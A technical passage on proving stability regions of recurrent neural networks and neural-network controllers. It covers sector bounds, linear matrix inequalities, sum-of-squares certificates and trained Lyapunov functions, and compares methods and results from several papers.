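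The constants α and β are lower and upper bounds on the slopes of the chords. For chords of tanh drawn from zero, the sector [0, 1] holds everywhere. If z stays between −z̄ and z̄, the lower bound rises to tanh(z̄)/z̄. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) defines the same bounds around any other point on the curve and calls them an offset local sector. In the two-neuron network, if the first pre-activation stays between 0 and 3.83, the chords of tanh drawn from its point at p have slopes between 0.0217 and 0.5.

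We want to prove that V falls whenever the sector inequalities hold. The S-procedure does this by adding the inequalities to the change in V with non-negative weights λᵢ. For a network F(x) = tanh(Wx + b), let z = We and require

φᵀPφ − eᵀPe + Σᵢ λᵢ(φᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)(βᵢzᵢ − φᵢ) < 0

for every pair of vectors e and φ that are not both zero. We treat φ here as a free variable and forget that it came from tanh. For the network's actual φ the sum is non-negative, so the part before it, which is the change in V, must be negative.

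The left side is a quadratic form in e and φ whose coefficients are linear in P and the weights. The requirement is therefore a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex constraint that a matrix linear in the unknowns be positive definite (here, after a change of sign). Standard solvers can find a P or report that none exists.

The sector bounds hold only while the pre-activations stay in their ranges, so we need a further constraint that keeps them there throughout the ellipsoid. If wᵢ is the ith row of W, the ellipsoid eᵀPe ≤ 1 lies in the slab |wᵢe| ≤ z̄ᵢ exactly when wᵢP⁻¹wᵢᵀ ≤ z̄ᵢ², which we can also write as an LMI. Without this constraint, the decrease proof may use bounds that fail inside the ellipsoid.

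In the two-neuron network, the LMI gives the same result as the chord calculation. With P = I, α = 0 and both weights equal to 2, its left side becomes −|e|² + 2βφᵀWe − |φ|², which is at most −|e|² + 4β|φ||e| − |φ|². This bound is negative for all nonzero pairs (e, φ) exactly when β < 1/2, so the slab constraint again allows every disc of radius below 1.328.

If we use only the sector bounds on φ and not the fact that it came from tanh, the certificate has to work for every function in the sector, including ones that change from step to step. That makes a certificate harder to find, but La Bella and colleagues point out that such a certificate tolerates some error in the model, since it covers any activation that satisfies the same bounds.

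### Why a global test fails

If the sector inequality holds for all z, a solution to the LMI proves global stability, so the LMI has no solution for a network with a second attractor.

Sector bounds also show where the method breaks down, and any second fixed point, even a saddle, is enough. Suppose p′ is another fixed point and e′ = p′ − p. Let dᵢ be the slope of neuron i's activation along the chord from p to p′. Because both points are fixed, multiplying each entry of We′ by its dᵢ gives e′. If every dᵢ lies in its sector, the LMI has to cover a linear system that maps e′ to itself, so V cannot decrease at e′.

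In the two-neuron network, the chords to the saddle at the origin and to the other attractor −p all have slope exactly 1/2. In a disc of radius above 1.328, both pre-activations can change sign, so both sectors include this slope and the LMI has no solution with V equal to squared distance. The limit of the sector method for discs is therefore 1.328, regardless of the solver.

A global test can also fail when there is no second fixed point. The global sector of tanh contains slopes 0 and 1, so the same V must decrease for both the linearization and the system with its activations switched off. La Bella and colleagues prove this for their global LMI. The condition rules out any controller with an integrator (a state that adds up past errors), because the integrator has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 when the activations are switched off.

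Requiring a model to pass a global test can also make it wrong. Frank, Shakib and Staab (2026) generated data from a two-state system in which some trajectories diverge, and fitted models to it. The model constrained to satisfy a global sector condition converged even from states where the true system diverges. Its normalized error on test data was 0.0164, compared with 0.0016 for a model with no stability constraint and 0.0006 for one with only a regional condition. Each model took about 50 minutes to train on a laptop.

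### Two regional tests for recurrent networks

La Bella and colleagues give two regional tests for networks with their attractor at the origin and an activation σ with slope 1 there. They write the network as

x → Ax + Bq(y), with y = Cx,

where A is the linearization, y contains the pre-activations and q(y) = y − σ(y) measures how far each activation falls short of its tangent at zero. For a plain network F(x) = σ(Wx), both A and C are equal to W, and B is −I.

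The saturation test compares σ with sat(y), which clips y to the interval from −1 to 1. Engineers who study controllers with limited power have a sharper bound for clipping than a plain sector. Let dz(y) = y − sat(y) be the part that clipping cuts off, and let H be any matrix of the right size. At every state where all entries of Hx lie between −1 and 1,

dz(y)·(sat(y) + Hx) ≥ 0

in each coordinate. The reason is that dz(y) is nonzero only where sat(y) has reached 1 or −1, and adding a number no larger than 1 in size can't reverse its sign. The solver can choose H, and in doing so it chooses the region in which the bound holds.

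Tanh is close to the clipping function sat. The difference sat(y) − tanh(y) has the same sign as y and magnitude at most 0.2384|y|, where the constant is 1 − tanh(1), reached at y = 1. For the softer activation y/(1 + |y|), the exact constant is 0.5, and the paper uses a valid but slightly looser 0.52. Combining the two bounds by the S-procedure gives a single LMI, which yields the ellipsoid and H together.

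A stable linearization does not guarantee that this LMI has a solution. La Bella and colleagues prove that a solution exists for some small enough constant if and only if A is stable, but the activation determines the constant, which may be too large. For example, the one-dimensional map x → 1.9x − tanh(x) has slope 0.9 at zero, and the origin attracts every x with |x| < 0.58. The saturation test cannot certify any of this region because 0.9 + 0.2384 is more than 1.

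Their narrowed-sector test uses a local sector of the kind described above. For a chosen h > 0, the chord slope σ(y)/y is at least h/(1 + h) as long as |y| is below some limit ȳ(h). With tanh and h = 1, the slope is at least 1/2 up to ȳ = 1.915. Increasing h brings the lower line closer to the tangent but shortens the range where the bound holds.

This test is feasible exactly when A is stable. If A is unstable, no quadratic V decreases near the origin, so the test is infeasible. If A is stable, we can take P from the Lyapunov equation and make h large enough that the sector allows almost no nonlinear error. The decrease condition then has a solution, which remains valid as we shrink the ellipsoid, so we can shrink it until the pre-activations are within ±ȳ(h). Feasibility does not guarantee any minimum size, and the ellipsoid may be tiny.

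The difficulty is that h multiplies another unknown, so the inequality is linear only once we have fixed h. La Bella and colleagues start from an estimate of the smallest feasible h, increase it in steps, solve an LMI at each step and keep the best ellipsoid. (Both versions of the paper print the objective for the starting value with the wrong sign.)

### What changes away from the origin

Moving p to the origin gives activations that break these assumptions, but we can adapt the narrowed-sector test by replacing the line of slope 1 with an upper chord bound β, computing α and β for each neuron from its own range, and using the general LMI above. As the ranges shrink, both bounds approach the activation's slope at the attractor, so for small enough ranges the LMI is still feasible exactly when the Jacobian is stable.

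The saturation test would naturally compare tanh with a clipping function shifted in the same way. However, clipping is flat at a pre-activation of 1.915, and its chords from that point can be either flatter or steeper than those of tanh. The chord to 1 has slope 0 for clipping and 0.214 for tanh, while the chord to 0 has slope 0.522 for clipping and 0.5 for tanh. The one-sided bound with constant 0.2384 therefore no longer applies, and we would need a two-sided bound with constants for each attractor.

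### Choosing the ellipsoid

An LMI usually has many solutions, so we need a criterion for choosing one. La Bella and colleagues write the ellipsoid as xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ 1. Maximizing log det S gives the ellipsoid with the largest volume. Maximizing γ subject to S − γI having no negative eigenvalue gives the ellipsoid that contains the largest ball around the attractor, whose radius is √γ. Both problems are convex.

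The two objectives give very different regions for the two-neuron network. Maximizing the ball with the chord bounds gives discs with radius as close to 1.328 as we like. Maximizing the area gives an ellipse stretched along the separatrix, with semi-axes of 0.9575 and 4.79. Its area is 14.4, compared with 5.5 for the disc, but it reaches only 0.9575 towards the separatrix, and a large part of it lies outside the square from −1 to 1 that every state enters after one step. The ball is the better objective for a safety claim about disturbances of a given size. If we know which states the network visits, it makes more sense to require the ellipsoid to contain them.

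### The simulations by La Bella and colleagues

The paper's example is a tank in which an alkaline flow controls the acidity of a solution. La Bella and colleagues collected 30,000 samples, one every 25 seconds, and fitted an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output weights. With three tanh neurons, the network reached a fit of 73% on validation data. They used the tests to design a feedback controller with an integrator, which brought the number of states to four. The global test had no solution, as expected with an integrator.

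The saturation test ran into numerical problems for networks of more than three neurons. The narrowed-sector test found a solution at every size La Bella and colleagues tried, up to 50 neurons. On the three-neuron network, where both tests worked, the saturation test gave the larger region. With both tests, the region shrank as the required controller performance increased. They plot the radii for a range of performance levels. They don't report run times, but they name the laptop and solver and note that solving the LMIs repeatedly may be slow.

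The saturation test does not always give larger regions. For the map x → 1.4x − tanh(x), the true region of attraction is |x| < 2.464. The narrowed sector certifies every shorter interval, while the saturation test certifies only |x| < 1.566. The paper also compares the tests on two different controllers, one designed with each test, and its narrowed-sector procedure uses the same h for every neuron. A separate value per neuron might close some of the gap, though searching for 50 values is much harder than searching for one.

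### Local sectors for neural controllers

Yin and colleagues apply sector bounds to a linear system controlled by a feedforward neural network. The state is that of the controlled system, and the activations are in several layers instead of one. They choose a range for the first layer's pre-activations, centred on the values at the attractor. Passing this range through the layers gives a guaranteed range for every other neuron, and each range gives a sector. One LMI then proves the decrease condition, and another ensures that the ellipsoid lies inside the set where the first layer's pre-activations stay in the chosen range.

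Yin and colleagues fix the sectors, and the range over which they hold, before solving for P. A narrow range gives tight sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a small set, while a wide range makes the sectors so loose that the LMI may have no solution. They suggest trying a grid of widths and keeping the best result. La Bella and colleagues contrast this with their own tests, which optimize the range. The contrast holds for the saturation test, where the solver finds H directly, but the narrowed-sector test also searches a grid, over h.

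Yin and colleagues' explicit formula for tanh leaves the upper slope at β = 1, which is too loose to give a certificate at the attractor p of the two-neuron network. With slope 1 in both neurons, the deviation from p evolves under W, which doubles it in the direction (1, −1), so no P can work. They note that β can be tightened, and setting it to 1/2 here gives a certificate with radius 1.328.

They tested the method on two nonlinear systems, an inverted pendulum and a car keeping to its lane, each with a controller trained by reinforcement learning that has two layers of 32 tanh neurons. For the pendulum, they put sector and slope bounds on the difference between the angle and its sine, which hold for angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees). The certified ellipse must lie within both that range and the range of the controller's first layer.

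The car has four states and travels at 28 metres per second, and the analysis allows for an unknown steering error of up to 10%. Yin and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same 64 neurons, one using only local sectors and the other adding constraints that link each neuron's activation at one step to its activation at the next. The added constraints rely on the slope of tanh being bounded everywhere. They raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. Yin and colleagues describe the determinant as proportional to volume, but volume grows with its square root, so the region became about 1.85 times as large. The widest first-layer range for which the LMI had a solution also rose from 0.67 to 1.4.

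The sharper description adds one state per neuron to the analysis, and P grows accordingly. For the car, it adds 64 states to the original four.

### Where ellipsoids and LMIs run out

An ellipsoid centred on p is convex and symmetric, but a region of attraction need not be either. If the boundary comes close to p on one side, the ellipsoid must stay equally close to p on the opposite side, however far the region extends there. When the region curves around an obstacle or has long arms, any quadratic V leaves most of it uncertified. Polynomials of higher degree can follow such boundaries more closely but require more computation.

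*A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (2026) gives an example in which an ellipsoid is a poor fit even for a convex region of attraction. The system is dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2tanh(x₁ + x₂). Adding the equations shows that ζ = x₁ + x₂ obeys dζ/dt = ζ − 2tanh(ζ), so ζ goes to zero exactly when it starts with |ζ| < 1.915. This is the same number as in the two-neuron network because it solves the same equation. The region of attraction is therefore an infinite strip, and an ellipsoid can cover only a bounded part of it. The paper recovers the whole strip with a function that is zero along a line instead of at a single point. This is enough because η = x₁ − x₂ obeys dη/dt = −η + 2tanh(ζ), so η goes to zero when ζ does.

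The other limit is network size. For a plain network of 50 neurons, the saturation test has 3,875 unknowns and a main matrix with 200 rows, while the narrowed-sector test has 1,325 unknowns and 150 rows. At 1,000 neurons, P alone has 500,500 unknown entries. A general-purpose solver factorizes a matrix with one row per unknown at every iteration, so its run time grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of neurons. Doubling the network therefore multiplies the time by about 64. Harting and colleagues list computing time and numerical trouble as reasons to look for other methods, and add that the resulting regions are generally conservative. La Bella and colleagues suggest using solvers that exploit sparse matrices, or replacing the LMI with simpler constraints, but they do not test either.

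A solver using floating-point arithmetic satisfies the inequalities only up to a tolerance, so the P it returns may violate them slightly and invalidate the proof. Yin and colleagues either require a margin of 10⁻⁶ or check afterwards that the constraint holds strictly. For a rigorous certificate, the margin must exceed the accumulated rounding error. Factorizing the final matrix in interval arithmetic can confirm this. The check takes a single factorization, so it remains feasible for networks well beyond the size at which finding P becomes impractical.

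## Polynomial certificates by sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial V of higher degree can fit a region of attraction that an ellipsoid fits poorly, but its decrease condition is harder to prove. We can tell whether a quadratic form is ever negative by checking the eigenvalues of one matrix, but deciding this for a polynomial of degree four or more is computationally hard in general. Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming instead tests whether the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. This is easier to check, and a polynomial that passes can't be negative anywhere.

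### How a solver finds the squares

Take the polynomial x⁴ − x² + 1. We list the monomials up to half its degree in a vector z = (1, x, x²) and look for a symmetric matrix Q for which zᵀQz equals the polynomial. Copying the coefficients onto the diagonal gives 1, −1 and 1, and the negative entry means that this matrix proves nothing. But 1·x² and x·x are the same monomial, so we can shift weight between their entries:

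Q = [[1, 0, a], [0, −1 − 2a, 0], [a, 0, 1]]

represents the same polynomial for every a. With a = −1, Q has no negative eigenvalues, and factorizing it gives (x² − 1)² + x².

In general, a polynomial of degree 2d is SOS exactly when it has such a representation with a positive semidefinite Q (a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues), a theorem that *Sequential sum-of-squares programming for analysis of nonlinear systems* (Cunis and Legat, 2022) credits to Parrilo. Q is the polynomial's Gram matrix. Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of Q, so finding Q is a semidefinite program, the same kind of convex problem as an LMI. The polynomial's own coefficients can also be unknowns if they enter linearly, so the solver can choose V and prove the inequality in one computation.

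Some non-negative polynomials are not SOS. The standard example is Motzkin's x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. Every non-negative polynomial in one variable is SOS, but with more variables a failed search for an SOS decomposition does not show that the polynomial is negative somewhere.

### Restricting the decrease condition with a multiplier

A network with several attractors can't satisfy the decrease condition everywhere, so we need to prove it on a sublevel set only. For the system dx/dt = −x + x³, the origin attracts exactly the states with |x| < 1. With V = x², the rate of decrease is −dV/dt = 2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative for |x| > 1 and therefore not SOS. We want to prove that it is positive where γ − x² ≥ 0, apart from the origin. We subtract this constraint, multiplied by the polynomial 2x²:

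2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(γ − x²) = 2(1 − γ)x².

For γ < 1 the right side is positive at every x except 0. Inside the sublevel set the subtracted term is non-negative, so −dV/dt is at least 2(1 − γ)x² there. This certifies the interval |x| < √γ for every γ < 1, and the union of these intervals is the whole region of attraction.

The multiplier 2x² plays the role of the weights in the S-procedure of the previous section, but it varies with the state. A constant multiplier would fail here because the term −2x⁴ would remain. In general, we look for an SOS polynomial s such that

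−∇V·f − ρ − s(γ − V) is SOS,

where ρ is a small positive definite polynomial that makes the decrease strict. We also require V − ρ to be SOS, so that V is positive away from the attractor. For a recurrent map, V(x) − V(F(x)) replaces −∇V·f.

### Describing a network with polynomials

The method needs polynomials, and trained networks rarely are. The remedy is to treat each neuron's output y as an extra variable and to relate it to the pre-activation v by polynomial constraints, each with its own multiplier. For a ReLU neuron, three constraints describe the function exactly:

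y ≥ 0, y − v ≥ 0, y(y − v) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or v, and the inequalities select the larger one. An inequality needs an SOS multiplier, but an equation's multiplier can be any polynomial because the term it multiplies is zero.

No polynomial equation describes tanh exactly, so we have to enclose it, for example in a sector. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that an enclosure allows several outputs for the same input. V must then decrease for all of them, including outputs the network never produces.

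Raising the degree of V does not make up for a loose enclosure of tanh. In the two-neuron network, a quadratic V with sector bounds certified discs of radius up to 1.328, and a quartic V with the same bounds can't certify a larger one. In any larger disc, both sectors include the slope 1/2, so they admit a system in which every state between p and the origin is an equilibrium. No function of any degree can decrease at an equilibrium, so certifying a larger disc requires a tighter enclosure of tanh.

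One can also replace tanh with a function that polynomials describe exactly. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, propose Rtanh(v) = 4v/(v² + 4). Its output y = Rtanh(v) satisfies the polynomial equation y(v² + 4) = 4v. They made this replacement in an inverted-pendulum controller with five layers of five neurons. With a quartic V, the certified region had an area of 58, compared with 0.94 for the original controller with tanh enclosed in sectors. The larger region is certified only for the modified controller.

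The two-neuron network shows both the benefit and the risk. With Rtanh instead of tanh, the attractor moves to (1, −1). On the line x₂ = −x₁, the map becomes a → 2a/(a² + 1), and with V = (a − 1)² the decrease in one step, multiplied by (a² + 1)², is

(a − 1)²(a² − a + 2)(a² + a).

Since a² − a + 2 = (a − ½)² + 7/4, this has the form σ₀ + aσ₁ with σ₀ and σ₁ both SOS. V therefore decreases at every positive a except 1. One step takes any positive a into the interval from 0 to 1, so every positive a converges to 1. This is an exact polynomial certificate for the whole half-line.

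But Rtanh decreases towards zero when v exceeds 2. The state (10, 9) has x₁ > x₂ and converges to p under tanh. Under Rtanh it moves to about (0.71, 0.95), on the other side of the separatrix, and the network reaches the opposite decision.

A proof about the original network must account for the approximation error. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, approximate tanh(v) by cv/√(1 + c²v²), which also has an exact polynomial description. With their c = 1.171, the approximation stays within about 0.045 of tanh everywhere. They suggest adding an error variable δ with a fixed bound, but leave the details to later work. Because this bound does not shrink to zero at the attractor, we can't guarantee that V decreases near it. We can therefore prove at most convergence to a small neighbourhood of the attractor,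 and a quadratic certificate from the linearization must then cover that neighbourhood.

### The procedure for neural feedback loops

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, apply these ideas in continuous time to a physical system that has state z and is controlled by a feedforward network. Their procedure has the following steps.

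1. Make the system's equations polynomial. For a pendulum, they introduce a variable for the difference between the angle and its sine, and bound it by a sector.
2. Choose a box of states around the attractor.
3. Pass the limits of the box through the layers to get a guaranteed range for each neuron, and use these ranges to tighten the constraints on the activations.
4. Search for V and the multipliers with an SOS program that requires decrease throughout the box. If the solver finds none, shrink the box and return to step 3.
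5. With V fixed, find the largest level γ whose sublevel set fits in the box.

Let d(z) ≥ 0 be the constraint for one side of the box. Step 5 requires |z|ᵏ(V − γ) + p·d to be SOS, where p is an SOS multiplier and k is even. Beyond that side, d is negative, so V must be at least γ. Imposing this condition for every side keeps the set where V < γ inside the box.

As printed, the condition in step 4 allows dV/dt to be zero, so it proves that trajectories stay in the region but not that they converge. Subtracting a small positive definite term, as in the general condition above, makes it prove convergence too.

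Their first example is a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring whose force has a cubic term, controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of two neurons. Using a quartic V, they proved that every state converges. When they instead linearized the system and put a sector bound on the cubic term, they could certify only a circle of radius 0.2. The oscillator is globally stable even without the controller, so this example mainly tests the method. The discrete-time version was too large to solve, partly because it involves polynomials of higher degree. If f is cubic and V is quartic, ∇V·f has degree 6, but substituting a cubic map into V gives degree 12. This higher degree is a disadvantage for recurrent maps.

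The second system has three states and is unstable without its controller, a tanh network with five layers of five neurons. In a cube with sides of length 6, a quadratic V gave a region that closely matched the true one, as estimated by exhaustive simulation. The third system is an inverted pendulum with a tanh controller of the same size. In a box of ±0.3 radians and ±1.4 radians per second, a quartic V gave a visibly larger region than a method with more elaborate quadratic constraints, while the methods of Yin and colleagues and of Korda returned no solution. Treating the inverse of the arm length as another variable made it possible to certify the pendulum for every length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, but only with a quadratic V and in a box of ±0.1 by ±0.3.

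### Describing the loop at two successive steps

In discrete time, Korda lets V depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state. For a ReLU network, V can then be a different polynomial on each piece of the state space where the network is linear, while remaining continuous. The decrease condition compares V at two successive steps, so it needs the neurons' outputs at both. The constraints must therefore describe the loop from the state through the controller and the system to the next state, and through the controller again.

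Detailleur and colleagues extend this method to controllers with memory, including plain recurrent networks, by adding the controller's internal state to the state of the system. They count LSTMs among these controllers. The equations in their paper contain no products of gates and states, but such products are polynomials, so an SOS program can include them.

They also explain why a decrease on a chosen set Q does not suffice. Under the map x → 2x, every state except zero moves away from the origin. Yet V = (x² − 4)²/5 is an SOS polynomial and falls by at least x² per step on |x| ≤ ½, because V has a local maximum at the origin and its values fall as the state moves away. Korda's global method needs no extra check, because a non-negative, continuous V that falls by at least |x|² at every step on the whole space must have its minimum at the origin. The same argument works on any closed, forward-invariant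 set.

Detailleur and colleagues therefore search for a forward invariant set directly. They write it as σ(x) ≤ α, where σ is an SOS polynomial that is zero at the origin, and require that one step from any point in the set stays in the set and that V decreases on it. The certified region is then a sublevel set of σ rather than of V, so V can have whatever shape makes the decrease easiest to prove.

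The method starts from the quadratic function given by the linearization and alternates between two problems. The first enlarges α while keeping σ fixed. The second changes σ while keeping certain multipliers fixed, under the constraint that the new region contains the old one.

Their test system has two states, one of which grows by 5% per step without control. Since the control force is limited, no controller can stabilize the system from every state. They trained a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons on 62,500 samples from a model predictive controller and added two neurons to limit its output. With σ quartic and the other polynomials of degree up to six, the algorithm stopped after seven iterations at α = 2.84. The region is smaller than the set of states where the predictive controller's optimization problem has a solution, but it includes some states outside that set. In a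 second example, a damped mass on a spring with a bounded input, a quartic V proved global stability.

### Searching for V and the multipliers together

The condition for a sublevel set contains the product s(γ − V). If s and V are both unknown, their coefficients multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. We can see this in the earlier example by giving the multiplier an unknown size c. With s = cx², the polynomial that must be SOS is

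(2 − cγ)x² + (c − 2)x⁴,

which requires c ≥ 2 and cγ ≤ 2. The pairs (c, γ) = (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) both satisfy these conditions, but their midpoint (3, 0.75) does not. In a convex problem, the midpoint of two solutions is always a solution.

Alternating methods fix one factor at a time. If we start from c = 4, the largest possible γ is 0.5. With γ fixed at 0.5, any c between 2 and 4 is allowed. If the solver returns the middle value, 3, γ can rise to 0.667 in the next round. Returning the middle value each time then raises γ to 0.8, 0.889, and so on towards 1. If the solver returns 4 again, the search stalls at γ = 0.5, half the best level.

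Cunis and Legat update all unknowns at once. They replace the product with its linear approximation at the current guess, solve the resulting convex problem, use a line search to decide how far to move, and repeat. With full steps, this takes the example from (4, 0.5) to (2, 0.75) and then to the optimum (2, 1). Under regularity conditions, they prove convergence only from starting points close enough to a solution.

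The comparison of the two approaches uses a two-state polynomial model of an aircraft's short-period motion and a four-state polynomial model of its longitudinal motion. Neither model contains a neural network. In the table, b measures how much a reference shape of fixed proportions can be enlarged and still fit inside the certified region, and the times are for a quad-core 2.8 GHz processor.

| States | Degree of V | b, sequential | Time | b, alternating | Time |
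|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.515 | 2.77 s | 1.514 | 10.94 s |
| 2 | 4 | 1.772 | 3.70 s | 1.760 | 48.06 s |
| 4 | 2 | 0.354 | 9.28 s | 0.353 | 113.21 s |
| 4 | 4 | 2.788 | 25.24 s | 2.749 | 465.50 s |

The sequential method was 4 to 18 times faster and reached slightly larger regions. These solve times are the only ones available for comparison, since neither Newton and Papachristodoulou nor Detailleur and colleagues report any for their neural controllers. Moving from a quadratic to a quartic V helped only a little with two states but raised b almost eightfold with four.

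Some of these results need an exact check before they count as proofs. In the last sequential run, the solver stopped early with numerical problems, and the constraints held only to a tolerance of 1.52 × 10⁻⁵, while the margin ρ in the decrease condition was 10⁻⁶|x|². The matrix that Detailleur and colleagues print for σ has a zero on its diagonal and entries up to about 10⁻⁵ in the same row. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so the printed σ is not exactly SOS.

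One can repair this by writing the error in the coefficients as zᵀRz. Q + R then represents the intended polynomial exactly, and it is positive semidefinite if the smallest eigenvalue of Q exceeds the norm of R. This requires all the eigenvalues of Q to be positive, so one should first remove from z any monomials that can't occur, such as the constant 1 when the polynomial is zero at the origin.

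### How the cost grows

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the Gram matrix has one row for each monomial up to degree d, or (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. A quartic in 20 variables has a 231 × 231 matrix, and a quartic in 100 variables has a 5,151 × 5,151 matrix. The number of coefficients to match grows even faster, from 10,626 to about 4.6 million.

Neurons count as variables too. For a recurrent network with 50 neurons, the decrease condition involves 50 states and 50 activations, so the Gram matrix for a quartic V has 5,151 rows. The quadratic tests in the previous section needed 150 to 200 rows for the same network. Detailleur and colleagues analysed a controller with only two states, but adding 12 neurons, one output and a second copy of all of these for the next step gives 30 variables. A full polynomial of degree six would have a Gram matrix with 5,456 rows, and they used a selection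 of monomials instead.

Slope constraints between pairs of neurons require more computation, because 25 neurons form 300 pairs. Newton and Papachristodoulou propose exploiting sparsity. This suits feedforward networks, because each layer receives input only from the one before. A recurrent layer in which every neuron feeds every other is much less sparse.

### Regions from data

SOS programs can also work with measurements of an unknown system. Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru (2025), in *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming*, assume that the system obeys dx/dt = f(x) with f unknown, and that they have exact samples yᵢ = f(xᵢ) and a number M that bounds how fast f can change (a Lipschitz bound). The velocity y at any state x must then satisfy

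|y − yᵢ| ≤ M|x − xᵢ| for every sample i.

Squaring turns these into polynomial inequalities, which can replace the model in an SOS program. The resulting region contains the states from which the system stays in an allowed set until time T and is in a chosen target set at time T. To get a region of attraction from it, we need a target set that already lies inside a certified region.

The numerical results in the paper are outer approximations, which contain every state that could reach the target under at least one system consistent with the data. A certificate needs the set of states that reach the target under every such system. Khattabi and colleagues explain how to compute an inner approximation of this set by taking the complement of an outer approximation of the states that could miss the target or leave the allowed set. They do not test this method numerically.

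In their one-dimensional example, with target |x| ≤ 0.25, T = 1 and M = 1, the true region is |x| ≤ 0.34. Three samples give an outer limit of 0.408 and, assuming the fastest outward motion that the data allow, a guaranteed limit of 0.25/e ≈ 0.092. Two more samples, at x = ±0.3, raise the guaranteed limit to about 0.322.

The guarantee requires M to be a true upper bound and the samples to be free of error. If M is too small, the constraints may exclude the real system, and if it is much too large, they barely narrow down the possible systems. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy for a trained network, since we can evaluate it as precisely as we like and bound its slope from the weights. But we also know the network's map, and constraints that describe its neurons are usually tighter. The method is more useful for physical systems that have no reliable model.

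### When to choose SOS

A quadratic certificate is the sensible first attempt, because it takes much less computation and supplies the starting point for the SOS searches above. If its ellipsoid already contains the disturbances of interest, SOS is unnecessary. SOS is worth the extra computation when the ellipsoid is too small, the states and neurons together number at most a few dozen, and polynomials describe the network exactly or nearly so. Small ReLU networks and polynomial models fit these conditions best. For tanh networks, it is better to tighten the enclosure before raising the degree of V.

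The search for a polynomial Lyapunov function also produces the proof, apart from the check for rounding errors. A neural Lyapunov function needs a separate verification step, but it can take shapes that would require a polynomial of very high degree, and the search for it does not involve a Gram matrix. For a network with 50 recurrent neurons, a neural function is usually better.

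## Training a neural Lyapunov function

A neural Lyapunov function is a feedforward network that takes a state x and returns a number V(x). We train it separately from the recurrent network under study, until V appears to fall at every step of the recurrent map.

### Building in the zero at the attractor

A quadratic V is the squared length of the deviation e = x − p after a linear change of coordinates, and an SOS polynomial is the squared length of a vector built from monomials that the user must choose. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) replaced the monomials with a trained network φ and set V(x) = |φ(e)|². A sublevel set then contains the states that φ maps into a ball, and it need not be convex because φ can be nonlinear.

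This V is never negative, but it must also be zero at the attractor and nowhere else. Richards and colleagues ensured this by building φ without biases, with activations such as tanh that are zero only at zero, and with weight matrices that send no nonzero vector to zero. The upper block of each matrix is GᵀG + εI, which is positive definite for every G, so training can change G freely.

Without biases, a network with tanh activations satisfies φ(−e) = −φ(e), so V has the same value at e and −e, and its sublevel sets are symmetric about the attractor, as ellipsoids are. The pendulum that Richards and colleagues used as a test has a symmetric region of attraction, but in the two-neuron network, a symmetric certified region around p can't extend farther on the far side of p than the mirror image of the separatrix.

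A network N with biases avoids this restriction if we subtract its value at the attractor:

V(x) = eᵀPe + |N(x) − N(p)|².

Here P comes from the Lyapunov equation for the linearization. Whatever the weights of N, both terms of V are zero at p and the first is positive everywhere else. If N starts with small weights, V starts close to the quadratic function, and training then changes its shape. Near p, V is approximately eᵀ(P + DᵀD)e, where D is the Jacobian of N at p. To check that V still decreases near p after training, we only need to confirm that all eigenvalues of Jᵀ(P + DᵀD)J − (P + DᵀD) are negative.

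*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) replaces the quadratic term with λ|Re|₁, where R is an invertible matrix and |·|₁ is the sum of absolute values. With a ReLU network, this makes V piecewise linear, which the paper's exact solver requires. The paper also constrains the weights so that V increases along every ray from the attractor p. V then has no other local minima, but each sublevel set must contain the straight segment from p to every state in the set. A sublevel set therefore can't match a region of attraction that curves so much that the segment from p to some of its states leaves the region.

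### Penalties and simulated labels

The most direct training loss averages max(0, V(F(x)) − V(x)) over sampled states, so only violations of the decrease condition count. It should apply only inside the region of attraction, which we don't know in advance. If we apply it inside the current sublevel set, the optimizer can lower the loss by shrinking that set until few samples remain in it. The loss therefore needs another term that rewards a larger set.

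Richards and colleagues took this term from simulations. In each round, their algorithm:

1. finds the largest sublevel set on which it can certify the decrease condition;
2. samples states from a somewhat larger sublevel set and simulates each one for a fixed number of steps;
3. labels a state safe if it starts or ends in the certified set, and unsafe otherwise;
4. trains V to be below 1 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones, with a penalty for violated decrease at the safe states.

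A safe label is reliable, apart from rounding errors, because every state in the certified set converges, but an unsafe label may be wrong because the state might have reached that set a few steps later.

The certificate requires V's change to be below −Lτ at every point of a grid, where L bounds how fast the change can vary across states and τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. This guarantees that V also decreases at the states between grid points. The condition can't hold at or very near the attractor, where V's change goes to zero, so a local certificate has to cover a small neighbourhood of it.

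The test system was a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque and a fixed linear controller. With three layers of 64 tanh neurons, the certified set grew to cover most of the true region. It was larger than both the ellipsoid and the set from a sixth-degree SOS polynomial, though the polynomial was at a disadvantage because the SOS program did not include the torque limit. Richards and colleagues note that the certified set may shrink from one round to the next and need not converge to the true region.

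### Why the Zubov equation marks the whole region

Ordinary Lyapunov functions satisfy an inequality, but so do many functions that cover only a small part of the region of attraction. Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution determines the region exactly. For recurrent networks we need the version for maps, which Serry, Li and colleagues (2025) derive in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*.

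With Q = I, the quadratic function from the Lyapunov equation is the total of the squared deviations along the linearized trajectory. Now take the same total along the real trajectory:

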